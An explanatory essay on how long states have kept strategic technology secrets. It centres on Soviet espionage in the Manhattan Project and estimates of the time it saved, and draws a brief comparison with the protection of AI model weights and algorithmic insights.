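# How Long States Have Kept Strategic Technology Secrets from Rivals, and How AI Secrets Differ

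## What counts as a strategic technology secret, and how to measure how long it lasts

Since the 1940s, governments have faced the question of how long a state that leads in a decisive technology can keep a determined rival from catching up. It has come up over the atomic bomb, military aircraft, quiet submarines and stealth (shaping and coating an aircraft so that radar barely detects it). The leading state usually tried to keep the know-how to itself, but part of it usually got out.

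Well-placed people have long disagreed about how long secrets last. Hanson Baldwin, an American military journalist, held in 1946 that nobody can keep a military secret for long. Vannevar Bush, who had run the US government's wartime research office, told newspaper editors in 1948 that people who argued this way were ignoring the facts. His example was the detection of submarines by pulses, which the United States had worked on for years and, he said, had kept secret, to its great good fortune in the Second World War. Both remarks appear in *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook for the US officials who decide what to classify, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online. A later panel of scientists advising the Pentagon took a view closer to Baldwin's. Defense Science Board (1970) guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on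 average, and warned against counting on more than one year for anything vital.

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Baldwin added that military secrets nearly always lose their importance in time. That claim is about their value and has little to do with whether anyone stole them. To compare the bomb, a submarine propeller and an AI model, one has to define what the secret was in each case and what it means for it to last.

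A strategic technology secret is technical knowledge that a state protects because a rival that had it would gain military or strategic power. This excludes many other things governments classify, such as the date of an invasion. FAS's *Subjective and Objective Secrets* reproduces testimony from February 1946 in which the physicist L. N. Ridenour explained the difference to a Senate committee. He said that if a man thinks of a number and refuses to tell it, nobody else can find it out, but if he refuses to tell the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount a bomb needs, he only forces others to work it out for themselves.

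An invasion date fits into a few words, and anyone who steals it can understand it. Its owner can change it at the last moment, and it expires when the troops land. Technical knowledge fills long reports that only specialists can read, and it may stay useful for decades. A state cannot change a fact of nature after a spy learns it. Above all, a competent rival can discover such knowledge on its own, so protecting it only "buys time", in the handbook's phrase.

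### The layers of a secret

In October 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, told a House committee that there were about three classes of secret, although people spoke of "the secret of the bomb" as if it were one thing. The first class, established scientific facts, was not secret, he said. The second was the solutions to hundreds of practical problems, such as how to purify metals, which other nations could also solve if they spent the money, labour and time. The largest class, in his view, was the skill of American workers and managers, which he did not expect anyone else to acquire soon.

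Groves's scheme is more useful when divided more finely into the knowledge that a technology is possible, its design, the manufacturing method, the workers' tacit knowledge, and the materials. Each can leak or stay secret independently of the others.

The hardest thing to hide about a technology is that it is possible. The Defense Science Board panel wrote that no state had ever managed to keep the truly important discoveries secret, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can be made to work or that hypersonic flight is possible. Using a weapon shows everyone at once that it is possible, and a rival government then knows that a programme of its own would have an achievable goal.

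Design means the physical principle together with the shapes, dimensions and arrangement that use it. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official account of the atomic bomb project, the *Smyth Report* (Smyth, 1945), which gave the administrative history and basic science but left out whatever military security forbade. Some physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and sonar during the war and had no part in the bomb, then held seminars to work out the physics behind the report and turned their notes into a book. According to an account in Princeton Alumni Weekly, by a writer whose father belonged to the group, they submitted the book in 1946, security worries delayed it until 1948, and officials persuaded them to drop their discussion of implosion, the method of squeezing a bomb's core with explosives. This is a family recollection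 and so limited evidence, but it fits Ridenour's point, because outsiders with the right training had reached a subject that the government considered among its most sensitive.

The manufacturing method is how to make the thing reliably and in quantity. The 1970 panel thought secrecy was most useful for this kind of knowledge, especially detailed drawings and special production techniques, which it compared to the trade secrets of private firms. It thought basic research was hardly worth classifying and suggested that the volume of classified technical information could shrink by as much as 90 percent. Six years later, the Defense Science Board's *Export of U.S. Technology* (1976), by a task force under J. Fred Bucy, called control of design and manufacturing know-how vital to American technological superiority. The first panel wanted less secrecy and the second was advising on exports, but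 they picked out much the same kind of knowledge to protect.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and that documents do not fully convey. The CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor* describes it, for nuclear weapons, as what people learn by building and developing a bomb. This knowledge is far harder for a spy to copy than a drawing.

The last category is materials, which includes enriched uranium, special alloys, and the plant that produces them. Strictly, these are not information, so classification does not protect them. FAS's handbook assigns their protection to export controls and similar measures, which also have to cover industrial skills.

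Different layers of information about one weapon can therefore have very different histories. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* follows the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb from an icon of nuclear secrecy to something people could find on the internet and in children's textbooks. Yet the United States kept some weapon design data and some information on separating uranium isotopes classified for more than 40 years. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) defines a secret as knowledge that some people have and that certain others are meant not to have. A document can stay classified long after those others have read it, so how long a government classified something is a poor guide to how long it was secret.

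### How secrets get out

Six routes account for most of the losses:

- Insiders, people with authorised access, pass the information to the rival, as Soviet sources inside the Manhattan Project did.
- A state runs an organised programme of purchase and theft, and Congressional Research Service (1982) described the Soviet one as a massive, well-planned national effort with approval from the highest levels of party and government.
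- Intruders break into a computer network and copy files, often from another country.
- A rival captures or otherwise obtains the hardware and reverse-engineers it, that is, works out how the makers built it by examining the thing itself.
- The owner, or its scientists, publish the information openly.
- The rival's own researchers make the same discovery, with no help from anyone.

Carelessness contributes to several of these. Project workers talk in restaurants and at conferences, and the FAS handbook describes conversations between colleagues in insecure places as a suspected major source of leaks. Such leaks seldom reveal a whole design. In cases favourable to the state keeping the secret, they consist of small, partly wrong fragments spread over time and place.

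FAS's *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to the handbook, gives a simple formula for deliberate betrayal. The probability that someone passes a secret to an adversary equals *k* × *N*, where *N* is the number of people who know it and *k* is the chance that any one cleared person will do so. The appendix puts *k* at about 1 in 100,000, based on publicly reported spy cases. If 10,000 people know the secret, the chance of a deliberate leak is then about 10 percent. The appendix gives its values as possibly accurate to within a factor of ten, so the true figure could be as low as 1 percent or higher than 50 percent. The risk from overheard conversations grows faster, roughly with the square of *N*, because the number of possible conversations does.

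A government can reduce *N*, search bags and vet its staff, but these measures don't prevent independent discovery. According to the handbook, if every security measure works as planned, the secret lasts until the rival discovers it unaided or the owner chooses to release it.

### Three ways to measure how long it lasted

Historians and officials often give a single figure for how long a secret lasted, and three different quantities can lie behind it.

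One is how long the information stayed out of the rival's hands, counted from the day the leading state had it. Another is the lead, the time between one state fielding a capability and its rival fielding a comparable one. The last is time saved, meaning how much sooner the rival got the capability than it would have without the stolen information. As sums:

lead = rival's fielding date − leader's fielding date

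time saved = rival's fielding date without theft − rival's actual fielding date

Added together, they give the lead that the first state would have had if nobody had stolen anything.

Suppose State A finishes designing a new kind of submarine in 2000 and puts it to sea in 2005. Its rival, State B, has good spies but poor shipyards. An insider gives B the complete drawings in 2002, but B can't make the special steel. It has to build a plant and train welders, so its own submarine goes to sea only in 2017. Without the drawings, it would have taken until 2020. Now suppose instead that the rival is State C, which has excellent shipyards and steals nothing. C's engineers reach the same performance with a different design, and their submarine goes to sea in 2007, though A's drawings are still secret in 2030.

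| | Rival B, with the stolen drawings | Rival C, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| A's design stayed secret for | 2 years | at least 30 years |
| Rival's boat at sea | 2017 | 2007 |
| A's lead | 12 years | 2 years |
| Time saved by theft | 3 years | none |

A's security service failed to keep the secret from B almost at once, but A still had the better submarine for twelve years. A lost its advantage over C after only two years, even though nothing leaked. Judging the two cases by the date of the leak would wrongly suggest that A's advantage lasted longer against C.

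The terms used in the older literature make this mistake easy to make. The FAS handbook uses "lead time" for the period during which classified information about a weapon stays out of an adversary's hands. The table lists this period as the time the design stayed secret, and it has no fixed relation to the lead. The handbook also notes that technical information takes time to spread even when nobody hides it, so secrecy deserves credit only for the delay beyond that baseline.

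Secrecy also does not explain the whole of a lead. Ridenour distinguished security by concealment from security by achievement, which means staying ahead by working faster. The 1970 panel similarly warned that any lead would be temporary unless another advance followed it. It also claimed that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research. The panel could not know how those fields would have fared under continued secrecy, so the example is suggestive at most. Still, secrecy may slow the leader's own work, which is another reason a lead can shrink during a long period of secrecy.

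Fielding a weapon makes it even harder to measure how long its secrets last. Once a submarine or an aircraft is in service, a rival can watch it perform, and many more people know how it works. Its performance may stop being secret in the same year the lead begins, while how its hull was made stays secret for another generation.

### What the historical record leaves out

The historical record makes secrecy look stronger than it was, because a theft that nobody noticed does not appear in any history. The estimate of one spy per 100,000 cleared people comes from cases that became public, and the US Defense Department's count of 93 espionage agents for roughly 1978 to 1988 includes only those who were detected.

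It also leaves out successes, because historians don't know about secrets that never leaked and that their owners still keep. Bush could talk about pulse detection only because the war was over and the secret had served its purpose. This makes secrecy look less effective than it was, and nobody knows how far the two errors offset each other.

Even a known case can be hard to date, because a rival that makes an important military discovery will usually classify it too, as FAS's handbook points out. The leading state may then keep guarding something the rival already has. Its officials rely on intelligence agencies to learn what the rival knows, and those agencies may be wrong.

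Time saved is the least reliable of the three quantities because it depends on an estimate of when B would have succeeded without the theft. Satellites could confirm that B's boat sailed in 2017, but the claim that B would otherwise have needed until 2020 is a judgement about its scientists, budget and luck. With the same observable facts, an estimate of 2018 would mean the theft saved one year, and an estimate of 2025 would mean it saved eight. Officials with full access to classified files found this judgement very difficult to make about their own rivals, which is why they usually declined to set expiry dates for technical secrets in advance. The 1970 panel's figures of one and five years have the same weakness, and the panel itself called them a guess.

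### What AI developers keep secret

The companies that build the most capable AI systems guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The companies also guard algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, warns that stolen insights could let an adversary make years of progress more quickly, but it does not estimate what any particular theft would be worth. People who want such estimates have turned to the histories of the atomic bomb, the bomber and the submarine, for which at least some of the dates are known. *Tech-Politik*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a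 Washington think tank, covers roundtables with historians about technological rivalry and acknowledges that no analogy is perfect. One of those historians, Michael Gordin of Princeton, thought the early Soviet-American scientific competition was worth studying because it was so unlike the present one.

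## How Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded American secrets of the Second World War, but Soviet intelligence began to learn about it in 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed. The first reports came from Britain, which had started its own bomb programme earlier. By June 1945 at the latest, a month before the first test explosion, Soviet agents also had technical information about the plutonium bomb from inside the American laboratory that designed it.

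### Whom the security system was meant to stop

In 1939 refugee physicists in the United States tried to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing papers on uranium fission, but most scientists agreed only after war had broken out in Europe. When the army took over the bomb programme in 1942, its security officers focused on Germany and Japan. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, project leaders wanted to keep the Axis powers from learning that the Allies were interested in atomic weapons, so that Germany would not speed up its own work and the bomb would come as a surprise. The Soviet Union was an ally. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, ranks it fourth among the targets of American counterintelligence, behind Germany and then Japan and Italy,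 which were roughly level.

General Groves relied mainly on compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their job requires. The army divided up plant blueprints so that no one could see much of the whole, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. In June 1943 the laboratories at Chicago and at Los Alamos, the New Mexico site that designed the bomb, agreed on which subjects they could discuss with each other, who could discuss them, and how. Most plant workers did not know what their plant made. At one uranium plant in Tennessee, officials gave the workers a plausible but false account of the process.

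Officers vetted recruits and investigated more closely anyone whose record raised doubts, such as scientists newly arrived from abroad. They censored the mail at Los Alamos, listened to telephone calls and gave leading scientists bodyguards who also served as drivers. The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, drawing on the project's declassified history, describes one undercover agent who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years and others who posed as electricians, exterminators and gamblers. Censors checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. In June 1943 the government also asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium, plutonium and several other substances.

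Groves also applied the need-to-know rule to members of Congress. Until 1944 the project ran on money already set aside for the War Department. When it needed at least $600 million for a single year, the Secretary of War, Vannevar Bush and the army's chief of staff briefed a few congressional leaders, who got the money approved without telling most of their colleagues. In February 1945 Congressman Albert Engel refused to approve the next budget on trust. The Secretary of War had to enlist another congressman to talk him out of objecting on the floor of the House.

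People who worked on the Manhattan Project disagreed about whether compartmentalisation slowed the work. Leo Szilard, a physicist and critic of the policy, told Congress after the war that it had kept scientists from realising that they could produce enough light uranium for bombs. He estimated that without it they could have had the material eighteen months earlier. James Franck accepted that the army had been right to insist on the policy, but he also thought it had wasted talent and time. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that working under the policy was like having his hands tied. Groves believed that it made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks.

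Los Alamos made a large exception to the rule. Carr (2020) explains in *Oscar Seborer*, a study published by the laboratory, that scientific staff there had broader access than other employees. Senior scientists, including the most damaging spy, could attend technical meetings that cut across the laboratory's divisions.

### Spies the officers caught

The system did stop some Soviet spying, mainly at Berkeley and Chicago. In 1943 Joseph Weinberg, a student of J. Robert Oppenheimer, brought a local Communist organiser notes on his work at Berkeley and offered to help the Soviet Union. The FBI had bugged the organiser's house, and Weinberg lost his place in the project.

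In Chicago, FBI agents saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey meeting Arthur Adams, an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. Hiskey held a reserve commission in the army, which called him up and posted him to a remote part of Canada. The National Counterintelligence Center describes an unnamed officer, almost certainly Hiskey, whose baggage contained highly classified material from the Chicago laboratory. Security officials confiscated the material and sent him to the Pacific. Klehr and Haynes, in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, count Hiskey among those who got away with spying.

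Haynes explains that counterintelligence officers cared more about stopping leaks than winning convictions, so they removed people under serious suspicion without waiting for evidence that would stand up in court. This worked against anyone whom an agent saw with a Soviet official, but not against spies who had given nobody a reason to follow them.

### Six insiders

Two Soviet intelligence services, the GRU and the agency later called the KGB, were trying to get the bomb's secrets, and they did not always tell each other whom they had recruited. In the United States, the KGB had little success until 1944, but it then gained three sources at Los Alamos within about a year.

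Klaus Fuchs did the most damage. He was a German pastor's son who had joined the Communist Party as a student and fled the Nazis to Britain. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, one of the two physicists whose calculations had prompted the British bomb project, hired him for theoretical work. Once Fuchs understood the purpose of the work, he contacted Soviet intelligence through another Communist. He acted out of political conviction. He later took money, but told his courier that he did so to prove his loyalty.

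When the British sent Fuchs to the United States in late 1943, the GRU handed him over to the KGB, which assigned him a courier, an American chemist named Harry Gold. A courier carries material between a spy and a Soviet official so that the two never have to meet. For Fuchs and Gold's first meeting, in New York in February 1944, Fuchs was to carry a book and a tennis ball, and Gold was to wear gloves and carry a third glove. KGB officers complained to one another about how conspicuous these signals were.

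In New York, Fuchs reported on his work on uranium separation. After his transfer to Los Alamos, he passed on information about the plutonium bomb. Max Perutz, a scientist who had been interned with Fuchs in 1940, wrote in the London Review of Books that Fuchs simply drove secret documents out of the compound and gave them to his courier in a deserted street in the nearest town. When he had no documents, he wrote out equations and data from memory.

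British officials had vetted Fuchs and missed his politics. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, later told the House of Commons that the report of Fuchs's communism had come from the Gestapo, which called everybody a Communist, and that inquiries had not supported it. Perutz thought the truth had been easy to find, because a physicist friend of his had belonged to the same Communist cell as Fuchs at Bristol University. Norman Moss, Fuchs's biographer, replied that none of Fuchs's close friends knew he had been an active Communist in Germany. But by Moss's own account, Fuchs had openly defended the Soviet attack on Finland in an argument with his professor.

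Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at eighteen and was one of the youngest scientists at Los Alamos. While on leave in New York in October 1944, he went looking for Soviet intelligence and offered his services. His former college roommate made the first courier trip, and Lona Cohen, an American who worked for the KGB, later took over. Hall passed on information about the plutonium bomb and uranium separation.

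Half a century later, Hall said he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly on the bomb. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, suspects that Hall gave a tidier account in old age of a decision he had made at nineteen, and that ego played a part. But Hall gave a similar reason in 1944, according to extracts that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied from the agency's files. Hall said then that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. The balance of power was therefore one of his stated reasons from the beginning, though he may have had other motives too.

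The army drafted David Greenglass, a machinist, and sent him to Los Alamos because of his trade. He was a Communist, as was his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a large spy network in New York. Rosenberg and his wife Ethel first recruited Greenglass's wife, Ruth, because she could visit New Mexico without attracting notice. Greenglass agreed to spy in late 1944. He supplied information on components he had helped make and a sample of one. In June 1945, on a trip to see Fuchs, Gold also collected material at the Greenglasses' apartment in Albuquerque.

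The fourth Los Alamos spy was unknown to the public until Klehr and Haynes (2019) identified him as Oscar Seborer in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. He had studied electrical engineering and came from a family with close ties to the Communist Party. The army sent him first to Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, and in December 1944 to Los Alamos, where he worked on electronics and test measurements. Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company in New York, linked the Seborers to Soviet intelligence.

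Historians disagree about how much Seborer gave away. Needleman claimed that Seborer had handed over the formula for the bomb, and the New York Times suggested in 2020 that he probably knew more than the other three spies. Carr finds no evidence for this and thinks Seborer's access was about as valuable as Greenglass's. A 1947 KGB message supports Carr, describing the group as hardly used. The Soviets nevertheless gave Seborer a medal in 1964, and Klehr and Haynes think he may have given material to the GRU before the KGB took him over.

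George Koval was the only one of the six who had trained as a spy before joining the project. Born in the United States to Communist parents, he moved with them to the Soviet Union as a young man, took an engineering degree in Moscow and returned as a GRU agent. The US Army drafted him, tested him, gave him technical training and assigned him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later in Ohio. He left his Moscow degree off his forms. According to Haynes, his posting to the bomb project was pure luck. Little is known about who collected his reports or what they contained, because far less has come out of the GRU's archives than the KGB's. The GRU withdrew him to Moscow after the war, and the FBI did not realise he had been a spy until years later.

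Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked in the Canadian part of the joint project. He gave the GRU reactor data and a tiny sample of enriched uranium, dealing directly with an officer from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. He later said he had acted for the safety of mankind and not for gain. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the embassy, defected with papers that led investigators to Nunn May, and in 1946 a British court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

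Historians working from notes on KGB files estimate that spies passed about 10,000 pages from the project. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the staff were spying. The FAS handbook estimates that about one cleared person in 100,000 will betray a secret, which would imply roughly one spy in a workforce that exceeded 100,000 at its peak. At least seven are known at the American sites alone: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Seborer, Koval, Hiskey and Russell McNutt, an engineer who worked on the Oak Ridge plant designs. The handbook allows for an error of a factor of ten, and seven is within that range. But most of the workforce never saw a useful secret, and four of the seven worked at Los Alamos, which employed only a small fraction of the workforce. The estimate comes from later cases, and in the 1940s the Soviet Union had many more sympathisers among Western scientists and engineers than a rival state could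 normally expect.

### Why the officers missed them

Groves commissioned a classified official history of the project in late 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*. The project's historians acknowledged espionage attempts but believed that quick action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". The Federation of American Scientists dates this judgement to 1944, but *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Batvinis, 2014) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report that dates the security volume to December 1945. The later date would make the historians' confidence harder to excuse, because Gouzenko had defected three months earlier.

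The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* gives the counts that writers usually quote from the same history. Investigators handled over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. The Times called the espionage cases confirmed, but the history describes them as "suspected". Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been accidents. In 1943, for instance, investigators looked into clergymen in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

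Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions rather than on rooting out disloyalty. Officers took corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling documents, usually a reprimand and a warning. Spies like Fuchs had good reason to follow the rules in front of their colleagues. When Fuchs sat on a postwar committee that decided which atomic information to release, he always voted to keep it secret.

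The second reason was that the project needed scarce people quickly, a pressure that AI companies also face when they vet staff. Groves thought finishing the bomb mattered more than anything else, including doubts about someone's politics. In June 1943 an army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, might still be connected with the Communist Party, and recommended either replacing him or watching him closely. Groves ordered his clearance the next month, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". As far as anyone knows, Groves guessed right about Oppenheimer, who rebuffed repeated Soviet approaches. But this policy does not explain every failure. The army was short of technicians and took Koval on his test scores without discovering where he had studied, so nobody knowingly accepted the risk.

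Rivalry between the army and the FBI made matters worse. The army did not tell the FBI about the Manhattan Project, and Haynes says the bureau took a couple of years to work out that it existed. In 1944 both agencies were following Martin Kamen, a Berkeley chemist, without knowing about each other. When he went to lunch with a KGB officer posing as a Soviet diplomat, the two surveillance teams tried to enter the restaurant at the same moment, recognised each other and took opposite sides of the room.

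Better cooperation might have caught more people who met Soviet officials in public. It would probably not have caught Fuchs or Greenglass, who used couriers and were doing their assigned jobs. Wellerstein points out that Groves's security forces eavesdropped and read mail but did not catch any spies at Los Alamos.

### How codebreakers exposed the spies

American army codebreakers eventually found spies the guards had missed. In a project later called Venona, they worked to decode cables that Soviet intelligence officers had sent between the United States and Moscow. The cipher was secure only if nobody used the same page of the key twice, but the Soviets had issued some pages in duplicate. The work was slow, and the results came years after the war.

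The cables referred to spies by cover names, so the FBI had to match each name to a person. Few people fit the description of one spy, a senior scientist who had worked first in New York and then at Los Alamos, and by the late summer of 1949 the bureau had settled on Fuchs. He was then head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. The Americans told MI5, the British security service, and its interrogator got him to confess over several meetings. Fuchs seems to have expected to keep his job, but a court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison.

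Fuchs's description of his courier led the FBI to Gold, whom it already knew from industrial espionage cases. Agents searched Gold's home in May 1950 and found a map of Santa Fe, which he could not explain. He confessed, and recalled an army sergeant in Albuquerque and the address of the sergeant's apartment. By June the FBI had found Greenglass, who named Julius Rosenberg. Haynes thinks there would have been no Rosenberg case if the KGB had not sent the same courier to two spies at one laboratory. The Rosenbergs were executed in 1953.

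Hall had used different couriers, so Gold could not testify against him. The cables identified him, but prosecutors could not use them in court without revealing that the United States was reading Soviet messages. They needed a confession, and Hall did not confess when the FBI questioned him. By then he had moved away from weapons work, which made it easier to leave him alone. The government never charged him. It released the cables in 1995, and Hall came close to admitting his spying before he died in 1999.

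Seborer also went free because the FBI was protecting a source. The codebreakers had not deciphered any cable about him. Security reviews had turned up his Communist associations, but the FBI got its first hint that he had spied in 1954, from Jack Childs, an informant high in the American Communist Party. Needleman had confided in Childs. Seborer had left the country in 1951 and settled in the Soviet bloc. Questioning his friends would have risked exposing Childs, so agents limited their inquiries and used a worried relative's letter as a pretext for them. Seborer died in Moscow in 2015, and a representative of the Russian security service attended his funeral.

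## How much time the stolen plans saved the Soviet bomb

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union exploded its first four years and six weeks later, on 29 August 1949. The Soviet government did not announce it, but a few days later an American aircraft carrying filters picked up radioactive dust over the North Pacific, and President Truman announced the news on 23 September. On 20 September, CIA analysts had repeated their forecast that the "most probable date" for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953 (Burr 2009).

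The gap of nearly four years between the American forecast and the first Soviet bomb reflects both the theft and how little the analysts knew about the Soviet programme, so it does not show how much time spying saved. The analysts did not know about Fuchs, so in effect they were forecasting a programme without spies. The 1948 version of the forecast, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, said that nobody could determine the project's exact status. According to a State Department note on the July 1949 version, the analysts had proof that the Soviet Union was making heavy water, one of the two materials that can slow neutrons in a reactor running on natural uranium. They calculated that reactors of this type could not yield enough plutonium before mid-1951. They had heard no rumours about the other material, very pure graphite, which the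 Soviet reactor builders used.

### How Beria and Kurchatov used the reports

The earliest important document reached Moscow before the United States had decided to build a bomb. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a British government body, reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for one. *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, dates a Soviet agent's delivery of the report to October 1941, the month Vannevar Bush briefed President Roosevelt on it. Holloway wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Roosevelt told Bush to go ahead. Soviet leaders did nothing, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and intelligence, thought the material from his British agents was suspiciously good.

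Soviet physicists did not need the report to take the idea of a bomb seriously. In 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, using a method that Rudolf Peierls had published in 1940 after wondering whether he should. The war stopped their work before they could publish it. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes Soviet physicists as well prepared, since a Leningrad institute had built the first cyclotron in Europe and several of the physicists had trained at Cambridge.

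Stalin ordered a small atomic project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov became its scientific head. That autumn Kurchatov read the stolen reports and wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. He could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising Holloway's book, says he presented the stolen ideas in meetings and seminars as his own suggestions for research. The other physicists then did the research themselves.

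Beria trusted neither the spies nor the scientists, so he used each to check the other. He compared his physicists' experimental results with the American figures to see whether the physicists were on the right track and whether the Americans had planted the figures. This was prudent, but it limited the time that theft could save, because Soviet laboratories had to repeat a good deal of work whose answers Kurchatov already had.

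Hiroshima, rather than the spies' reports, led Stalin to speed up and expand the bomb project. In May 1945, after years of receiving stolen material, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed a decree creating a special committee and a directorate to build the plants, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense.

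According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb in October 1945. Khariton, by then the chief designer of the Soviet weapon, told The Independent that his group was already working on its own design, but relations with the Americans were getting worse and the American plan had been tested, so they decided to build the copy first. Fuchs and Hall had each sent information on this bomb without knowing about the other, which gave Beria some assurance that it was genuine. The people in charge could have lost their lives if the bomb failed, so they preferred a design that was sure to work over a better one that might not.

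Some of the most useful information was in the *Smyth Report*, which was on sale in American bookshops. It showed, among other things, which methods of producing the explosive material had worked. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin argues that Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for the thousands of engineers they drafted into the project. The stolen papers could not have been used this way, since hardly anyone was allowed to see them. Any time the *Smyth Report* saved should be counted separately from the time saved by spying, because the American government published the report itself.

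### Uranium

For much of the 1940s the Soviet project's worst shortage was uranium, which stolen reactor plans could not supply. The first Soviet reactor for producing plutonium took 150 tons of it. Soviet ores were poor, scattered and about ten times as expensive to extract as those of any other metal, according to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021). At the end of 1940 Soviet scientists had 1.5 tons of uranium. In spring 1945 the secret police, which had taken over the mines, counted 430 tons of ore.

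General Groves, meanwhile, was buying up the rest of the uranium, which he believed was rare. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves's secret purchasing trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply. Both sides also raced for the German stocks. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area due to pass to Soviet occupation, and American bombers hit the Oranienburg plant, north of Berlin, that had made Germany's uranium metal.

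In May 1945 a Soviet search party arrived in Berlin, with physicists dressed as secret police colonels. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, learned from a paint factory's records that a German firm had shipped several hundred tons of uranium. Military counterintelligence arrested one of the firm's managers, who said under interrogation that it was in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name. The two men found nothing in the first nine, but in the tenth they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a tannery (Oleynikov 2000, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*).

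The Soviets took about 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany in total. Their first experimental reactor used 46 tons and the plutonium reactor built in the Urals in 1948 used 150, so Oleynikov concludes that the German uranium was enough to start both. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that it had saved a year. In Oleynikov's account, it saved a year on the whole project, but in Holloway's, it saved a year only on the experimental reactor. Saving a year on that reactor would not necessarily have brought the bomb forward by a year, because the engineers still had to build the much larger Urals reactor.

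After that the uranium came mostly from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. American intelligence estimated in July 1949 that more than four-fifths of Soviet uranium production came from outside the country. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people in some capacity, about half of them in finding and mining uranium, according to official figures that Holloway quotes.

German scientists also helped, though less than Western newspapers supposed. Nikolaus Riehl, who had run uranium production for the Auer company, set up a plant to make uranium metal for the reactors and received the highest Soviet civilian honour after the 1949 test. Beria asked the inventor Manfred von Ardenne to build the bomb itself. Von Ardenne thought he would never see Germany again if he did, so he persuaded Beria to let him work on separating uranium isotopes instead. His group and others made many contributions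 to separation, but the 1949 bomb used plutonium, so this work mattered mainly for later weapons. Oleynikov judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without the Germans but built it sooner with them.

### Estimates of the time saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. Measured from August 1949, that estimate implies a saving of between 16 months and three years and four months. Burr, citing the same pages, puts the saving at "a year or two".

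Two pieces of evidence support a date around 1951. One is that the Soviet designers tested a bomb of their own design on 24 September 1951. They had worked on it alongside the copy, which took priority, so without the American plans they could perhaps have finished it earlier. But they had also learned a great deal from building the copy, and without that experience they might have finished later. Nobody can say which effect was larger.

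The other evidence comes from physicists who made forecasts before the public knew about the spies. Leo Szilard told Congress in 1945 that the Soviet Union might need six years. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and his colleague Frederick Seitz published an estimate in 1946 that implied a date of about 1951. These men knew how hard the work had been and respected Soviet physics, and they did not allow for stolen plans. Groves, who knew far more secrets, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. Gordin warns against reading too much into the agreement on five years. People repeated that number in 1945, 1947 and 1949, counting from the current year each time, and some meant a first test while others meant a stockpile.

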